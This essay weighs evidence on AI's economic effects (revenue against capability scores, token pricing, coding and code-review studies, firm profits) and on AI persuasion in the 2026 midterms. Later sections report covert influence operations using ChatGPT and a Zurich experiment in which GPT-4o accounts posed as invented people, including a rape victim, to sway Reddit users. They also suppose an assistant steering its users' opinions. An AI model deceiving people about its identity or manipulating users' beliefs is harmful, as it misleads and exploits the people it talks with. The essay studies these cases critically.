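The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported in August 2026 that the leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about 17% per point. The group uses this trend to predict when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. It guesses how much revenue a company with AI that capable would have, finds the matching ECI score, and estimates when models will reach it.

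But the ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year, so in the same data revenue also grew tenfold a year. If revenue had grown that fast only because more people heard about AI, and customers didn't care how good the models were, it would still have grown tenfold for every 15 points. Two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other.

A better test is whether the index and revenue speed up and slow down together. If every point added the same percentage to revenue and nothing else mattered, revenue would grow steadily when the index rose steadily. On Epoch AI's figures, the index has risen at a steady 14 points a year, but revenue has grown less evenly. The table uses the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and the last column assumes the index rises 14 points a year.

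| Period | Combined revenue, as a yearly rate | Growth per year | Growth per 15 ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7-fold | 5.2-fold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5-fold | 8.7-fold |

Either each point became more valuable in 2026, or something else began raising revenue faster. Accounting may explain part of the difference. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue while OpenAI counts only its own share, so Anthropic's rise makes the combined growth look somewhat faster than it was.

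The AI Futures Project expects the leading company's revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year from now on while the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, so it does not treat the tenfold figure as a law either. It also warns that its method leaves out how much computing power companies devote to serving customers and how much profit they make on it.

### Other reasons for revenue to grow

The most obvious alternative explanation for revenue growth is adoption. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) says that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 reported using AI tools by late 2024, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet at a similar stage. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many potential customers have not yet started using AI.

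New customers explain only part of Anthropic's revenue growth. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), which covers the company's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026. The customers that Anthropic already had a year earlier were also paying about nine times as much as before. This doesn't prove that better models explain the rest of the growth, since a firm can spend nine times as much by giving the same tool to nine times as many employees.

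More computing power also lets a company sell more, but it doesn't seem to explain all of Anthropic's revenue growth. The company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs were only four times as high, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). Revenue per dollar spent on computing had therefore risen almost fourfold. Spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose even faster than revenue, from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026. That spending could have brought in many customers, although rising sales also let a company spend more on finding customers.

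The effect of new products on revenue is harder to separate from the effect of capability. OpenAI earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year when its main product was GPT-3. After it launched ChatGPT and then GPT-4, its revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. The models had improved, but ordinary people could also now use them by typing into a box. You and Bye think something similar happened in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough to do much more of a programmer's work. Anthropic attributes its revenue growth to products such as Claude Code as well as demand for its models, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* (2026).

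If coding agents did cross a threshold, the extra revenue came from greater capability, but revenue did not rise evenly with capability. The few points of capability that made the agents reliable would have added far more revenue than the points before them. Future growth would then depend on how many similar thresholds remain, which nobody can determine by extrapolating past revenue.

### What buyers pay for a better model

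Comparing many models on sale at the same time avoids some of these problems, because adoption and the state of the economy are the same for all of them. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models. Customers pay by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. The paper measures capability with the Intelligence Index, a score that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles from eight benchmarks.

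On average, a model that scored one point higher cost 3.9% more per token, and one that scored 10 points higher cost nearly 50% more. But capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variance in the logarithm of price. At almost any level of capability, some models cost up to 100 times as much as others. Models that anyone can download and run cost almost 90% less than equally capable models that only their makers control.

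The 3.9% is an imperfect measure of what capability is worth to buyers. More capable models are often more expensive to run, so part of the higher price may just cover costs. Competition also keeps prices below what many customers would pay. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, though the model was presumably just as useful to customers. Sellers could no longer charge much because so many offered equally good models.

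Most customers don't buy the best model. The median token in December 2025 came from a model scoring 44, up from 30 in January. About 90% of tokens came from models scoring about 60 or less, while the best model available scored over 70. The models people used for programming had an average score of 51, compared with 32 for translation.

The low figure for translation is surprising because better models made translators faster and more accurate in Merali's experiment. The results probably differ because the two groups of customers are different. A professional translator's time costs far more than the tokens, so even a small improvement is worth paying for. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and one who automatically translates millions of short messages may care more about price. The returns to a better model therefore depend on the customer's other costs.

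Cheaper tokens don't explain the growth in revenue very well either. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% cut in price raises the number of tokens sold by 1.11%. If a seller halved its price, it would sell about 2.16 times as many tokens and its revenue would rise by 8%. But some of those sales would come from rivals offering the same model, so total spending on AI would rise by less or, more likely, fall. This is a short-run estimate, and over several years lower prices could lead firms to build products they wouldn't have considered before.

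### What happens when a new model comes out

A model's release is close to a natural experiment, because capability jumps on one day while most other things stay the same. Demirer and colleagues found that total token sales on OpenRouter stayed close to their trend when major models came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers switched to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one, and use of other companies' models barely changed.

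Only one release, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, clearly raised total use, and it was fast and cheap rather than the most capable. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, another cheap model, also seemed to bring in new demand rather than take it from rivals. These cases suggest that price and speed can matter more than capability when a customer decides whether to use AI at all.

However, the test would miss slow effects. A firm might need six months to build a product around a new model, and by then several other models will have come out. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* notes that many customers keep using an old model even though it is easy to switch models on OpenRouter, perhaps because they have built and tested their software around it.

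Revenue can also stay flat when customers gain a lot. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers who switched got a better model without paying much more. Researchers have to look at what customers produce to find such gains.

### The early picture in Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours. In 2023 and 2024, chatbots made practically no difference to either, even in occupations where many people used them. Workers said the chatbots saved them only about 3% of their time.

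A saving that small would be hard to find in pay records even if employers benefited from it, because many people's wages follow agreements that change slowly. The Danish data also predate the wide use of coding agents. They are good evidence that the first chatbots did not transform office work within two years, but little evidence about the models of 2026.

Firms can sensibly increase their AI spending rapidly even if the gains per worker are too small to notice in their accounts. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. For an employee who costs $80,000 a year, saving 2.6% of working time would cover the larger sum.

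### More code, but not much more software

AI has improved most visibly at programming, and programmers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, before and after adoption.

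One study measured coding activity in commits, the small batches of changes that developers save as they work. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the gains shrank at each later stage of production. Developers with all these tools started about 50% more projects but released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. App stores received more new apps, but total app downloads and use did not rise.

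Demirer and colleagues explain this with the weak-link idea behind Kremer's O-ring model. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for releasing it, and AI did little to speed up that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so each is a very poor replacement for the other. This elasticity corresponds to ρ = −3 in Kording and Marinescu's formula, whereas Kording and Marinescu assumed −0.67 for the whole economy.

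Suppose human effort stays fixed and the weights in the formula are such that 180% more coding yields 30% more releases. Unlimited coding would then yield only about 33% more releases in total, so better coding models could add almost nothing further unless they also took over some of the human work.

The missing downloads are weaker evidence of wasted effort. People have limited time for apps, so a much better app may replace a worse one without raising total use. Firms also write a lot of software for their own staff, and it never reaches an app store.

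The gap between writing and releasing software may also explain why programmers' estimates of AI's benefit are so high. The AI Futures Project cites surveys at Anthropic in which employees estimated their speed-up at 1.25 times with a model from September 2025 and 4 times with one from early 2026. The surveys covered different groups and summarised the answers differently, and people who build AI may overestimate how much it helps them. But programmers could also be right that they write code several times as fast, even if their company releases only slightly more software.

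### Review as the bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) identifies code review as one of the human bottlenecks. The study covered 802 developers at a single company that had set itself a "2x" productivity target. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally checks before they become part of the product. AI came to write about 90% of them.

| Measure | Before | After |
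|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by letting more changes through without a person checking them. Based on the figures in the table, the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled.

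The quality of the code has not obviously collapsed so far. The number of changes per developer rose by 80%, while the number they later had to undo rose by 40%, so the share they undid fell. Some faults take a long time to appear, though, and with fewer people reading the code, more of them may go unnoticed.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written changes may have been for harder tasks, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If they were not, reviewers were spending extra time on code that took almost no effort to write.

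This company's experience suggests a way around the limit that Demirer and colleagues found. If AI reviewers become reliable enough, human review will no longer limit output, which can then rise again. A more capable model would help by making fewer mistakes and finding other models' mistakes, even if it wrote no more code. The next bottleneck might be deciding which software is worth writing.

### Profits and revenue per employee

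The gains are harder to see across whole firms. OpenAI found no correlation between how much its business customers used AI and their revenue per employee, according to *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026). In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on profit from AI had not risen over the previous year.

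Neither result is strong evidence that AI has no effect. Revenue per employee differs greatly between industries for reasons unrelated to AI. An oil company can earn millions of dollars per employee, while a cleaning company earns a tiny fraction of that. If AI raised revenue per employee by 3%, a simple comparison between firms could easily miss it. A better comparison would follow the same firms as their use of AI changed.

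McKinsey's question has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure the size of the gain. A firm whose profits rose by 1% because of AI last year and by 5% this year would answer yes both times, so the share of firms answering yes can stay flat while the benefit grows. Competition can also keep gains from showing up in profits. If every accounting firm uses AI to cut its costs by 10% and lowers its fees to match, clients benefit but the firms' profits hardly change.

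Still, a large and general rise in productivity should by now have shown up in such data. One reason it hasn't may be the fixed cost of putting AI to work. MIT FutureTech gives the example of a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The bank must first adapt a model to its own data and arrange the computing. If this costs $200,000 and each answer saves $2, the bank needs 100,000 questions to break even. A smaller bank might never get that many, and would then lose money on the chatbot even if it did the job better than staff.

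More capable models could reduce this cost if they needed less adapting. But a firm may prefer to wait when models improve every few months, because the system it pays for today could soon be out of date.

Investors did not seem to expect a sudden transformation either, at least until September 2025. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term interest rates tended to fall after major model releases, according to MIT FutureTech. In standard theory, rates should rise if people expect to be much richer, because they have less reason to save, and also if they expect a catastrophe. The fall could therefore mean that investors were either less hopeful about growth or less afraid of disaster. The data predate the surge in revenue in 2026.

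### Persuasion in the midterm elections

In persuasion experiments, where participants had agreed to have a conversation, AI beat even elite debaters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for similar effects in the November 2026 US midterm elections and found none.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

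This rules out an enormous effect, but little else. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the advertisements. The polls would also have already counted any voters who changed their minds early. Most importantly, AI's advantage over people in the experiments came from long conversations full of facts, whereas an AI-generated advertisement is a fixed message that can't answer a viewer's objections.

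Some campaigns did use chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is much closer to the experiments. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20% kept talking for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations.

A strong laboratory effect can almost disappear when few people reply. If the 1.7% who replied had all had conversations as persuasive as those in Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, which moved opinion by 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would have been about 0.2 points. If 85% of that effect had then faded, as in those experiments, the lasting shift would have been about 0.03 points.

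### Covert campaigns and Reddit

Tadepalli also points to influence operations by foreign governments, which have strong motives and few scruples. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale for spread, meaning that none reached a real audience to any great extent. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because other people weren't replying.

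These were early operations that used older models, and OpenAI could report only the ones it caught. An operation that people mistook for ordinary conversation would be harder to catch and might be more effective. The same problem weakens Tadepalli's observation that the AI accounts he sees on social media are unconvincing, because he would not recognise a convincing one as AI.

In at least one case, AI has persuaded people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted comments written by GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that these accounts changed people's minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. In OpenAI's test with similar arguments, paid raters had put the same model at only about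 the 78th percentile.

The accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Much of their success may have come from these identities rather than from better reasoning, and a person willing to tell the same lies might have done as well. The experiment was widely condemned as unethical, but it does show that an AI persuader can succeed outside the laboratory when people want to read its arguments and believe that a person wrote them.

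Linch, writing for Forethought, rates today's AI between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion. That is lower than the experiments suggest, because Linch gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world. The rating also covers a much wider range of skills than the experiments did, including building relationships, attracting attention and starting new movements. AI could be mediocre at most of these even if it can beat a debater in a typed argument.

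### Attention and the cost of reaching people

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI conversations would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. These figures include the cost of reaching the voters.

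The saving is surprisingly small, given that an AI can hold a conversation for almost nothing. Most of the cost must come from finding people who will talk to it. Much of the cost would therefore remain even if the chatbot were cheaper or more persuasive, since better arguments can't affect the 98% of people who never reply.

It is less clear that AI has more trouble than people getting voters' attention. Tadepalli gives no reply rate for human volunteers who sent similar messages to similar voters. If that rate is also 1.7%, AI would keep its advantage among those who reply. If it is 5%, AI's lead in the laboratory would not make up for its smaller audience. A campaign could find out by randomly assigning each voter a human or an AI texter.

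### Trust and limited use

Tadepalli thinks that people in experiments also trust the AI more than voters would, and hold their opinions less firmly. His own figures are slight evidence against distrust being the main obstacle, because 10 to 20% of those who replied to the chatbot stayed for at least an hour, several times as long as a typical conversation in the experiments. However, people who distrusted the chatbot had probably ignored its first message, so those who stayed were likely to be unusually willing to talk. Some may already have been supporters, or may have been amusing themselves at the chatbot's expense.

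Another possibility is that AI persuasion works but hardly anyone has used it properly. Only a few campaigns tried chatbots in 2026, and the experiments that showed AI beating elite debaters had come out five months before the election. Such limited use would explain why no effect appeared in the national results, but not why the campaign that did use a chatbot got so few replies. If inexperience is the problem, reply rates should rise as campaigns learn to write better first messages, which should not happen if voters are tired of political texts.

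### Effects too small to detect

An effect can also be real and useful but too small to detect. With $10 million, a campaign could persuade 100,000 voters by traditional methods at the prices Simon quotes, or between 133,000 and 208,000 with AI. The extra votes could decide a close race, but in a national election with over 100 million voters they would amount to about a tenth of a percentage point at most, far less than the usual polling error.

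Effects would be hard to detect at such low reply rates, even in a well-designed experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points in vote share, a campaign would need to contact about a million voters and leave another million alone for comparison, which no ordinary campaign could do. The absence of visible effects is therefore strong evidence against AI having moved whole electorates, but only weak evidence against it having given some campaigns a modest advantage.

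Low attention and small effects together explain the evidence from 2026 fairly well, but both apply mainly to outsiders who have to interrupt people. The companies that make popular AI assistants have users who start the conversations themselves and often return every day. In an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which Linch cites, conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. An assistant that tried to change its users' opinions would already have their attention, and neither the midterm elections nor the influence operations tested how much it could change those opinions.
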